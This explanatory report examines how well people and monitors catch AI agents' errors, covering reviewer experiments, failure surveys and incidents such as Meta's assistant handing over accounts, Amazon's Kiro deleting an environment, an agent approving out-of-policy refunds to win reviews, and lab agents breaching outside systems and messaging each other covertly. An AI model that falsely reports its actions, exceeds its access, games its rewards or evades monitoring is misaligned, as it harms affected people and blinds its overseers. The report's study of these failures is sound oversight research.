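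Participants also rated their confidence that the code met every requirement. For 34 of the 43 missed defects, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 for defects that participants fixed and 4.12 for those they missed. They probably based their confidence on plausible code and a passed check, which looked the same whether or not the code had a hidden defect. Someone who had never thought of refunds, for example, would have no reason to doubt the total. One participant ran the test cases and the required check, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

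So a company learns little by asking reviewers how sure they are. Asking how thoroughly they checked is somewhat more useful, since participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Time was a clearer sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably show whether participants had caught the defect.

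Complacency may have set in within a single session of the experiment. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, the second group had only six people, and the two groups faced different mixes of tasks. Overall, participants fixed about 40 percent of hidden defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure in the same round.

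Feedback seems to have helped more. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Their tests were better targeted in the second round, though they didn't check more often. This suggests that people can learn to review an agent's work if someone tells them what they missed, but in most offices nobody knows what was missed.

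More skilled programmers also fixed more of the defects. The six beginners fixed 17 percent, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 percent and the seven advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results support the idea that people must be able to do the work to judge it, but they do not show that using agents makes people lose that ability.

The figures may not carry over to an ordinary workplace. A third of the tasks contained a hidden defect, which is probably far more than a company would tolerate. A reviewer who encounters a defect once a month may become more complacent than these participants did. But one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more, so professionals accountable for real bills might do better.

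### Failures that users expect to miss

Mittal and colleagues looked for a wider range of failures in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI tools, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They read posts to list categories of failure, used a language model to search for categories they had missed, and then had the model label the whole collection. In a sample that people also labelled, about 95 percent of the model's labels were correct, but it found only about two thirds of the failures. Across the whole collection, the model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted these failures into 23 categories.

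The most common complaint, at 15 percent, was that an agent kept running without making progress. A user will usually notice that from the waiting time or the bill. In 10 percent of failures, an agent reported actions it had not taken. These failures are more of a problem for reviewers, because many people rely on the agent's own summary. In one case, an agent reported updating 15 files, and the user later discovered that one had not changed.

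Posts like these can only describe failures that somebody noticed. To learn about the others, Mittal and colleagues showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users of agents and asked how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants generally rated the more serious failures as harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61. Failures rated as both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, and falsely claiming to have done something.

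These ratings are expectations, so they don't establish which failures users miss. Each category was rated by only 14 to 17 people, and some may have judged a failure serious because it would stay hidden. Participants' reports of their own experience are also uncertain evidence. Five of 17 said they had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, while 13 of 16 had encountered excessive flattery, which is visible on the screen. Anyone who hadn't noticed a bypass would have answered "no", so the true number could be higher than five.

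People also forget failures they did notice. Before seeing any scenarios, only half of the participants could describe a specific case in which an agent had failed them in this way, and together they named 14 of the 23 categories. None mentioned flattery. A company that asks its staff what the agent gets wrong will therefore probably get a short list. It would do better to show them concrete examples and ask which they recognise.

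### Whether supervising an agent weakens judgement

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because a person who mainly approves an agent's work gets less practice in gathering evidence and weighing alternatives, and so gradually becomes worse at reviewing. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train an agent on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the training favours confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve.

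The paper argues a position and reports no experiment of its own. It draws on research into earlier kinds of automation, studies of people using chatbots, and developers' accounts of how dull it is to supervise coding agents. The automation research goes back decades and makes the argument plausible. Some of the newer evidence is less direct. For example, an early finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity is weak evidence of whether an accountant will still spot a false invoice after a year of approving an agent's work.

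People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Participants in the programming experiment improved between rounds, which suggests that people can adapt when they learn what they missed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are different, because a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is still unfolding. To find out whether people adapt, researchers would have to follow reviewers for about a year, have half of them regularly do some of the work by hand, and plant errors to see which group finds more. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both regular manual work and planted errors to companies, which could gather this evidence as they go.

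*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, by La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), presents 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if AI agents took part in 2,078 computer-based job tasks. A small and now old language model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote the scenarios. In 1,420 of them (17 percent), workers stop questioning, checking or independently judging what the agent produces. Because the scenarios are hypothetical, this percentage is not evidence of how often workers' judgement fades in practice.

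These scenarios are imagined. The 17 percent measures how often a model wrote about this theme after a prompt told it to consider how people interact with agents, not how often the problem occurs at work. But 45 workers rated a sample of 450 scenarios from their own occupations at 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility.

The loss of checking belongs to a broader category of fading abilities, and 97 percent of the scenarios in that category involve AI that assists a worker rather than replacing one. That share is high partly by definition, because once the worker is gone, nobody is left whose skills could fade. The figure is still a useful warning for companies that keep an experienced clerk to supervise the agent. The clerk's judgement is a good safeguard in the first year, but it may be weaker by the fifth if the clerk no longer handles invoices.

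### How damage builds up over long work

An unnoticed error stays in the file, and the next piece of work builds on it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much language models damage a document over a series of edits. The three Microsoft researchers used real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography, and paired each edit with another that reverses it. In one task, a model had to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them into one file in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the final ledger has the same contents as the original, so any difference counts as damage and nobody has to write a correct answer for comparison.

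After ten such round trips (20 edits), the three strongest models had lost or corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73 and GPT 5.4 scored 72. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about half of the content.

About 80 percent of this damage came from a few severe failures, each of which lowered the score by at least 10 points in a single round trip. Between these failures, the models often returned the document almost intact. After the first round trip, 7 percent of Gemini's runs and 14 percent of GPT 5.4's had included a severe failure, rising to 38 and 55 percent by the tenth. A company that tests a model on one or two edits will therefore most likely see an excellent result, and may conclude that nobody needs to read the later results.

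The stronger models also damaged documents in a way that is probably harder to see. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. A reader is more likely to notice a missing ledger page than a payment changed from $200 to $800.

The test is harsher than most office work because nobody looked at the document between edits. The models tested are also no longer the newest, and Laban and colleagues found that the score of OpenAI's models rose from 15 to 72 between versions released 16 months apart. The 25 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for what companies can buy at the end of 2026. The pattern of rare but severe failures may persist even as scores improve. In this test, better models had fewer severe failures and had them later, but were no better at avoiding small ones.

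Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models edited it with almost no loss. Even the best model reached the researchers' standard of 98 percent in only 11 of the 52 fields. Good results from a coding agent are therefore weak evidence that a similar agent can maintain a ledger. Four models scored about 6 points lower on average when they had tools for editing files and running code, though the set-up was basic and a commercial product might well improve on it.

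Accounting work carries over from month to month in much the same way. AccountingBench, a 2025 test from the New York research company Penrose Labs, had models close a real software company's monthly books over one year and compared their results with those of human accountants. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of the accountants' after the first month. The models are now old, but the result shows why a one-month trial can mislead, because an error of 1 percent may look acceptable.

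Whether a small monthly error remains acceptable depends on whether it repeats. If a 1 percent error amounts to $5,000 and the agent makes the same mistake every month, the books are wrong by $60,000 after a year. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they partly cancel out, and the typical total is about √12 × $5,000, or $17,000. Repetition is a risk when software bases new entries on old ones. With Microsoft's payables agent, for example, a wrong booking that nobody corrects can become the pattern for the same supplier's next invoice.

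The software vendor DualEntry runs a different accounting test, which covers newer models. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 80.2 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 78.2 percent on 101 tasks, ranging from classifying transactions to the month-end close. Both models failed about one task in five, which is a good reason to keep checking their work. Because the test scores each task separately, it doesn't measure how inaccurate the books would become over a year.

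### What a steady error rate can hide

Companies with a lot of AI output can cite their own records as evidence that review still works. Software teams have especially good records because they log every change that a reviewer accepts, or "merges", and every accepted change that someone later undoes, or "reverts". Suppose a team adopts coding agents and its output doubles, while the shares of changes it merges and reverts stay the same. If the agents were writing worse code, or overloaded reviewers were letting more bad code through, one would expect the share of reverted changes to rise.

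A steady revert rate is reasonable evidence that quality has held, and better evidence than a feeling of productivity, but it can hide a rise in faults because a team reverts a change only after somebody finds the fault. For example, a hypothetical team used to merge 100 changes a month, 4 of them faulty, and it found and reverted half of the faulty ones. With agents it merges 200 changes a month, 16 of them faulty, and it finds and reverts a quarter of those. The revert rate is 2 percent in both cases, but the number of faults left in the product each month has risen from 2 to 12.

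The same records would also fit a team whose quality had not changed. That team would merge 200 changes, 8 of them faulty, and revert 4, which is again 2 percent of the changes merged. In either case the count would miss some faults, because programmers often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and other faults surface only after the period the records cover. Programmers will probably be quick to revert a change that crashes the program, but a fault like the ignored refund could remain for years.

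To tell the two teams apart, someone has to take random samples of changes from before and after the switch to AI agents and examine both with equal care, preferably without knowing which period each change came from. The reviewers who approved the changes are poorly placed to do this because they have already judged them correct.

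## In which documented cases did errors appear where nobody was checking?

In at least five organisations, AI or older automation made errors that were discovered mainly by outsiders. Three of the five had replaced people with the software or were about to, but nobody has shown that job cuts caused any of the failures. By contrast, customers noticed the worst of Amazon's outages at once. Commonwealth Bank is not among the five because rising call volumes exposed its misjudged cuts within weeks.

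### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026 Meta let an AI support assistant resolve account problems from start to finish, including resetting passwords. The company designed it to replace human support agents for routine account recovery, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Attackers discovered that the assistant would give them control of other people's accounts, which Meta blamed on a bug. Roth (2026), in *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta's AI chatbot*, reports that Meta notified the state of Maine that attackers had likely taken over 20,225 accounts.

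The weakness seems to have been open long before Meta acted. IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* cites a report that the technique had circulated in Telegram groups since March. The takeovers became widely known only after Meta's layoffs of 20 May, when attackers seized prominent accounts such as the dormant Obama White House profile. If the Telegram report is right, the detection lag was at least seven weeks. A Meta spokesperson then said the company had fixed the problem, but the next day more users reported losing their accounts.

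404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that some victims said they had no way to escalate their problem to a human. When Meta handed account recovery to the assistant, it also handed over the channel victims would have used to report the assistant's mistakes. Software could have flagged an unusual number of disputed recoveries, but only if owners had somewhere to dispute them.

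It is less clear whether layoffs contributed. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* mentions an unconfirmed report that layoffs and reassignments had shrunk Instagram's Trust and Safety division by 60 percent. That would fit what Reuters later found. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026) describes Project OT, a plan for AI agents to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60 percent, though Meta would not say which ones. The company laid off 10 percent of its staff in May and cancelled a second round planned for November. By then, internal data suggested that the agents were not raising productivity as much as Meta had hoped.

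The May layoffs can't have created a weakness that attackers were already using in March, though a smaller safety team might have taken longer to notice it. Human agents also sometimes give accounts to impostors, and Meta has published no figures for comparison.

### The Tessa chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, decided in 2023 to close its helpline and offer a chatbot called Tessa instead. A few full-time employees and many volunteers staffed the helpline, according to Gizmodo. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that NEDA made the decision after the employees voted to unionise, and former staff claimed that it had illegally fired them in retaliation. The decision may therefore have had little to do with how well Tessa worked.

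Tessa, NEDA's chatbot, gave people with eating disorders advice that could worsen their condition, such as counting calories. The activist Sharon Maxwell wrote on Instagram that her conversation with Tessa had turned into weight-loss advice. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* reports that NEDA at first dismissed her claims, then deleted its denial once there was evidence for them. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing the replacement.

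Nobody has established when the harmful answers began. Relevant gives 2022 as the year of Tessa's launch, so they could have gone unnoticed for anything from a few days to more than a year. NEDA's statement referred to "the current version" of the chatbot, which may mean an update introduced the problem.

NEDA's helpline was due to run until 1 June, and the chatbot Tessa was already offline by 31 May. The helpline's closure therefore probably did not cause the harmful answers, although some headlines describe Tessa as having already replaced the staff. NEDA learned of the problem from a member of the public and did not believe her at first, which suggests that nobody there was regularly reading Tessa's conversations.

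Experienced helpline workers would have been good at reviewing the replies of the chatbot, Tessa. Maxwell said it had told her to lose weight "safely and sustainably", which is unremarkable advice for most people but harmful to someone with anorexia. A reviewer who did not know the subject could easily have approved it, much as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment approved code that ignored refunds. Other faults could be found without expertise. In Gizmodo's tests, Tessa failed to respond to simple messages such as "I hate my body".

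### MSN's news pages

Microsoft laid off news editors and later published the kind of errors that editors are meant to catch. MSN is the default start page on devices running Microsoft's software. CNN reports that it employed more than 800 editors in 2018 to help select stories, and that Microsoft later laid off editors and told some of them that "automation" was replacing them. One contractor lost her job along with her whole team in May 2020. Entrepreneur reports dozens of layoffs that year and says it is unclear how many editors remained in 2023.

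The month after the layoffs, People Matters' *Another failed attempt of AI replacing humans* described the first known error, in which Microsoft's system reportedly put a photo of the singer Leigh-Anne Pinnock on a story about her bandmate Jade Thirlwall. In 2023, Microsoft's news site carried a false story that President Biden had fallen asleep during a moment of silence, and an obituary that insulted the basketball player it was about, according to The Decoder. The site also placed an automatically generated poll beside a Guardian article about a death. The Guardian complained that this had damaged its reputation, and Microsoft suspended such polls on all news articles, according to The Milsource's *Microsoft’s AI news tool is causing chaos* (2023).

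People tend to notice errors on a page with millions of readers, but each one can look like an isolated mistake. A company can correct a photo without asking whether its system keeps choosing unreliable publishers. The press was still reporting bad choices in November 2023, three and a half years after the layoffs, although Microsoft may have known about the pattern much earlier and accepted it.

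Former editors told CNN that MSN would not have featured such stories prominently without AI. They knew the old process well but had a reason to think highly of their own work. Nobody has published error rates for the site before and after the change, and human editors sometimes promote false stories too.

Microsoft also began moving in 2020 to a personalised feed, which an algorithm tailors to its audiences' interests, according to a company statement quoted in Slashdot's *CNN Criticizes Microsoft's 'Making a Mess of the News'*. An editor can read a single front page before it goes out, but even the 800 editors of 2018 could not have read a different page for every reader. They could have vetted the publishers whose stories entered the feed, and read a sample of what readers saw each day.

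### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency is the only organisation here with a measured error rate. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), followed fixed rules and was not AI in the current sense, so the case is a precedent for delegating decisions to software but offers little evidence about the errors language models make. It is also stronger evidence about delegation than about job cuts, because it is less clear whether MiDAS led the agency to cut jobs.

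MiDAS decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, it made fraud findings without human backup, including in cases dating back to 2007. Government Technology reports that it falsely accused about 20,000 people in that time. Some had to pay tens of thousands of dollars in fines. According to Bridge Michigan, the state's system was "designed to operate without human oversight".

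Many of the errors came from averaging quarterly wages. When the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reviewed a later batch of cases, it traced 72 percent of the reversals to this averaging. For example, a worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight. Spread evenly over the quarter, the wages come to $500 a week, so the worker appears to have been earning money while claiming to be unemployed, a mistake that one phone call to the employer would clear up.

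Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that 93 percent of the findings the state had reviewed by then were wrong. The 93 percent covers only cases that the computer decided alone. Staff were involved to some extent in about 28,000 others. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of those and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent. If the unreviewed cases were similar, about two thirds of all the fraud findings were wrong.

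Findings with some staff involvement were wrong 47.5 percent of the time, about half as often as those with none. A company that keeps one clerk to supervise an agent could therefore still see many errors. Some of the improvement may have come from differences between the cases, since the agency did not assign them to staff at random.

Journalists and the state's auditors did much to expose the problem. In the year before the Michigan Auditor General's critical report of April 2016, the local television station FOX 17 (2016) broadcast a series on innocent people accused of fraud. The audit called on the agency to explain its accusations better. That would also have helped the agency detect errors, because people can't easily point out a mistake if they don't know why they were accused. The agency issued automated findings for 675 days before it stopped, and the 93 percent error rate became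 public more than three years after the findings began.

### A reading list nobody read

In May 2025 two American newspapers, the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Chicago Sun-Times, printed a summer reading list of 15 books, only five of which were real, according to WORLD's *Newspapers publish AI-generated recommendations of fake books*. The other ten were invented titles attributed to real authors, such as *Tidewater*, attributed to Isabel Allende. The freelance writer Marco Buscaglia told 404 Media that he had generated part of the article with AI and couldn't believe he had missed the errors "because it's so obvious" (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*).

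Buscaglia had written the list for King Features, a Hearst company that supplies newspapers with ready-made content. King Features dismissed him and said he had not disclosed his use of AI. Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, said that nobody there had reviewed the section. Its marketing executive, Victor Lim, said the company had historically not reviewed such inserts, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Sun-Times relied on King Features, which relied at least partly on Buscaglia.

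Lim's explanation means that the check was already missing before the AI text appeared, so recent job cuts at the Sun-Times, if there were any, did not remove it. A writer who made up ten books without AI would also have got them into print. Few writers would do that, because someone who recommends a book has normally at least looked it up. This informal check protected the newspapers, and it disappeared when the writer began using AI, without any newspaper changing its staff or procedures.

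The errors went unreported for only a few days. The Inquirer printed the list on Thursday 15 May and the Sun-Times on Sunday 18 May. NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* describes how a reader posted a photo of the page on Tuesday 20 May. The lag was probably so short because any reader can look up a title in a minute. According to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*, the Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for the edition, and its chief executive called it unacceptable that the paper had not told readers the section came from outside its newsroom.

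### Amazon's outages

In Amazon's case, the dispute is mainly about how far AI was to blame. In December 2025, one of the company's cloud services was interrupted for about 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing anonymous employees, reported that Amazon's AI coding agent Kiro had been working autonomously on a problem and had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but the engineer working with it had broader permissions than usual, according to Gizmodo's summary.

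Amazon calls the story inaccurate and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use.

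In both accounts, somebody had too much access and a second person's approval was missing. The accounts differ on whether to blame the agent or the permissions. A company should worry about the permissions either way, since an agent can misuse them at any hour and much faster than an engineer could. Amazon was also encouraging staff to use Kiro, and its leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

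Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. The worst lasted six hours and locked customers out of checkout, prices and their account information. Detection was not difficult, as more than 22,000 users reported a problem to the outage tracker Downdetector, according to another Fortune article.

The Financial Times saw a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" and mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Someone later deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes, Fortune reports, citing the Financial Times. CNBC also saw internal documents that originally contained the reference,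 according to another Fortune article.

Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* repeats as fact the claim that Amazon introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, but the company denies it. Amazon also says the Financial Times has corrected some of its initial claims.

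Engineers wrote the note for colleagues before the publicity, so it deserves some weight, but it lists possible factors rather than the findings of an investigation. Even Amazon's own account shows how an old error can suddenly start to matter. The wiki page may have been wrong for months without causing harm, because engineers who knew the system ignored it or asked a colleague. An AI tool that reads every page may treat an abandoned one as current. The outage was visible immediately, but the error behind it was on a page that apparently nobody was responsible for updating. Nobody has established that job cuts contributed to either the December or the March episode.

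### Two stories about silent failure

A March 2026 CNBC article spread the phrase "silent failure at scale". Market Realist attributes it to Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft, who said that autonomous systems "don't always fail loudly". The article gave two examples from unnamed companies, and most of the people CNBC interviewed were executives who sell software or security. The examples are therefore best read as descriptions of what could plausibly happen.

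A drinks manufacturer changed its labels for the holidays, and its AI system failed to recognise the new ones and kept ordering more production, leaving hundreds of thousands of surplus units, according to DigitalToday. This could happen if the system counted only the cans it recognised. As the count fell towards zero, the system would order another run, but the new cans would carry the same unfamiliar label, so the count would stay low. Someone walking through the warehouse would see the problem if they knew the system was still ordering.

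In the second story, from Suja Viswesan of IBM, a customer service agent began approving refunds outside the company's policy. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* adds that the agent was trying to get positive reviews, which DigitalToday doesn't mention. Good reviews would have made the agent look successful, as closing tickets early did for the support agent in Mittal and colleagues' collection. Customers also have no reason to complain about an undeserved refund. To catch this, the company would need to compare total refunds with sales or read a sample of approvals.

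A company can easily test both mechanisms with invented data before it deploys an agent. But the stories don't include names, dates or amounts, so they can't show that such failures are common or how long they usually last.

### Failures that are in no list

Every list of AI failures leaves out the ones nobody noticed. *AI Gone Wrong* (Mousicos, 2023) is a record of AI errors that have made the news, which Mousicos was still updating in October 2026. Such a record grows when AI makes more errors, but also when more companies use AI or journalists become more interested in the subject.

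Errors that outsiders can see are more likely to reach the news. All the cases above except the two anonymous ones affected people outside the organisation or a service that customers used. None involves a back-office error such as an agent paying a supplier twice. Suppose companies make 100 unmonitored errors in public-facing work and another 100 in their back offices, and outsiders expose half of the first group but only 5 percent of the second. The press would then report 50 public-facing errors and 5 back-office ones, and readers would conclude that back-office errors were ten times rarer, although both were equally common. AI laboratories are a partial exception, because some have published detailed accounts of what their own agents did internally.

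Successes are also missing from the documented cases, since newspapers don't report on agents that pay invoices correctly. The cases show that certain failures can happen, but not how often. In Michigan the error rate is known because the state re-examined whole groups of decisions, including those nobody had complained about.

Incident lists can also make a disputed claim look settled. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes outages in Amazon's online store and cloud business to AI-assisted code changes. An AI system wrote the summary, and Amazon denies most of it. Press coverage has the same problem. TechRadar's *Meta thought AI could do the job instead of humans* describes Project OT as a plan to replace 60 percent of Meta's workforce, but 60 percent was the largest cut Meta considered for some teams.

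### How strong the evidence is

An official finding is the strongest evidence, because someone with access to the records has examined them. A company's admission is good evidence of facts that embarrass it, but weaker evidence that nothing else went wrong. Press reports vary in reliability with their sources, and an anecdote without names can't be checked. Different claims about one case can deserve different grades. For example, Meta has admitted the account takeovers, but only press reports date the technique to March. The grades in the table are for the claim that the error happened, and the table also shows where the role of AI is in dispute.

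| Case | Posts cut or replaced? | Best evidence of the error | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, 2013–2015 | Not established | Official finding | Unclear; automated findings ran for 22 months |
| Meta's support assistant, 2026 | Meant to replace human agents; number unknown | Company admission | At least seven weeks, if press reports are right |
| Tessa, 2023 | Yes, helpline closure announced | Company admission | Between a few days and more than a year |
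| Sun-Times and Inquirer list, 2025 | Not established | Company admission | Two days in Chicago, five in Philadelphia |
| MSN, 2020–2023 | Yes | Press reports; Microsoft suspended its polls | Unknown; reports of errors span more than three years |
| Amazon cloud service, December 2025 | Not established | Company admission; AI's role disputed | Unknown; the interruption lasted about 13 hours |
| Amazon store, March 2026 | Not established | Company admission; AI's role disputed except in one incident | Almost none for the outage; unknown for the outdated wiki |
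| Surplus cans and improper refunds | Unknown | Anecdote | Unknown |

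## What went unmonitored when AI laboratories delegated work to their own agents?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during training runs or evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. The agents had not replaced any staff, so the incidents are evidence about monitoring after delegation, not about what happens when a company cuts staff.

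### How much the laboratories delegate

The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have estimated 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Lines are a crude unit, since a thousand lines of routine set-up count for more than the ten lines that decide who gets a refund. Anthropic also found that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

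In August 2026 Claude also "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the term comes from the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works with no human in the loop). "Leads" is level 4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 3 it does large parts of the work under close direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so between 64 and 74 percent was at level 3.

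Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, according to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that more than half of its successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. That count excludes failed tasks, so agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help.

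All these figures are self-reported, and outsiders have checked little of the evidence behind them. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff, and in November METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. The review supports the claim that development has sped up, but it did not audit the 80 or 26 percent figures. Epoch AI tested more directly whether agents can do a job. In November, it gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its page *Our latest work*.

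### Monitoring 30,000 agents

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. No staff could read everything they do. Raj describes how software checks every action before the agent carries it out, and a separate system examines the activity afterwards. The first monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that month, so it must have blocked at least 21,000.

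The other system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. That could be a sensible use of people's time if the software ranks the transcripts well. The published numbers can't establish whether it does because they leave out problems that went unrecognised, as does a count of reverted code changes.

Anthropic has also added an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed code changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's website. The people who wrote and reviewed the code had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer is an improvement, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them. Claude now writes most of the code, reviews it and rates how much of the research it led, so a blind spot shared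 by different versions of Claude could affect all three tasks. People still review code too, and Anthropic describes their review as a new bottleneck, which suggests that some changes wait for a person to read them instead of going through unread.

One Anthropic employee describes what sounds like the loss of informal checking. Colleagues used to rely on each other for small favours, such as help getting a script running, and each favour created "a little mutual awareness". The employee says Claude is faster, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". A colleague who helped with a script would also see what it did, and might mention that its data was out of date. This is one person's impression, but it fits the idea that informal checking can decline even when everybody keeps their job.

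### How long the intrusions went unnoticed

The table compares four incidents. The Medicare dates are the best documented because the Australian parliament has published the correspondence. Both dates for the test of Google's Gemini model are unconfirmed.

| Incident in 2026 | Date of event | Laboratory learned | Public disclosure | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister | OpenAI, in a later review |
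| Anthropic evaluations that reached three real organisations | From April | Not established | 30 July, by Anthropic | Not established |
| OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI then identified its agents |
| Gemini test | May, reportedly | Not established | September, reportedly | Not established |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were the likely source. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to detect it, and might have taken much longer if Hugging Face had noticed nothing or kept quiet.

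In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had failed to monitor contact between its agents. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). If OpenAI believed the agents were isolated, it had little reason to look for messages between them.

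Anthropic's incidents happened in cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured and that the cases dated back to April. Probably no one checked whether the test environment let the agents reach systems that belonged to someone else. People who run such a test expect to see an agent attack a target, so an attack in the transcript would not look wrong to them unless they knew the target was real. Anthropic disclosed the incidents between three and four months after the earliest case, but the date on which it found out isn't established, so the detection lag is unknown.

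The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) mentions the Gemini incident alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Too little has been established about the Gemini incident to tell what Google was not monitoring.

Hugging Face's announcement seems to have prompted the laboratories to search records they already had. OpenAI began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs in response, and that review uncovered the Medicare breach. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had examined hundreds of millions of transcripts after the announcement and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites.

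### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach arose from an ordinary task, in which OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the answer, then accessed non-public material on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The review also identified activity at three other Australian government bodies, though the material downloaded from one of them appears to have been public.

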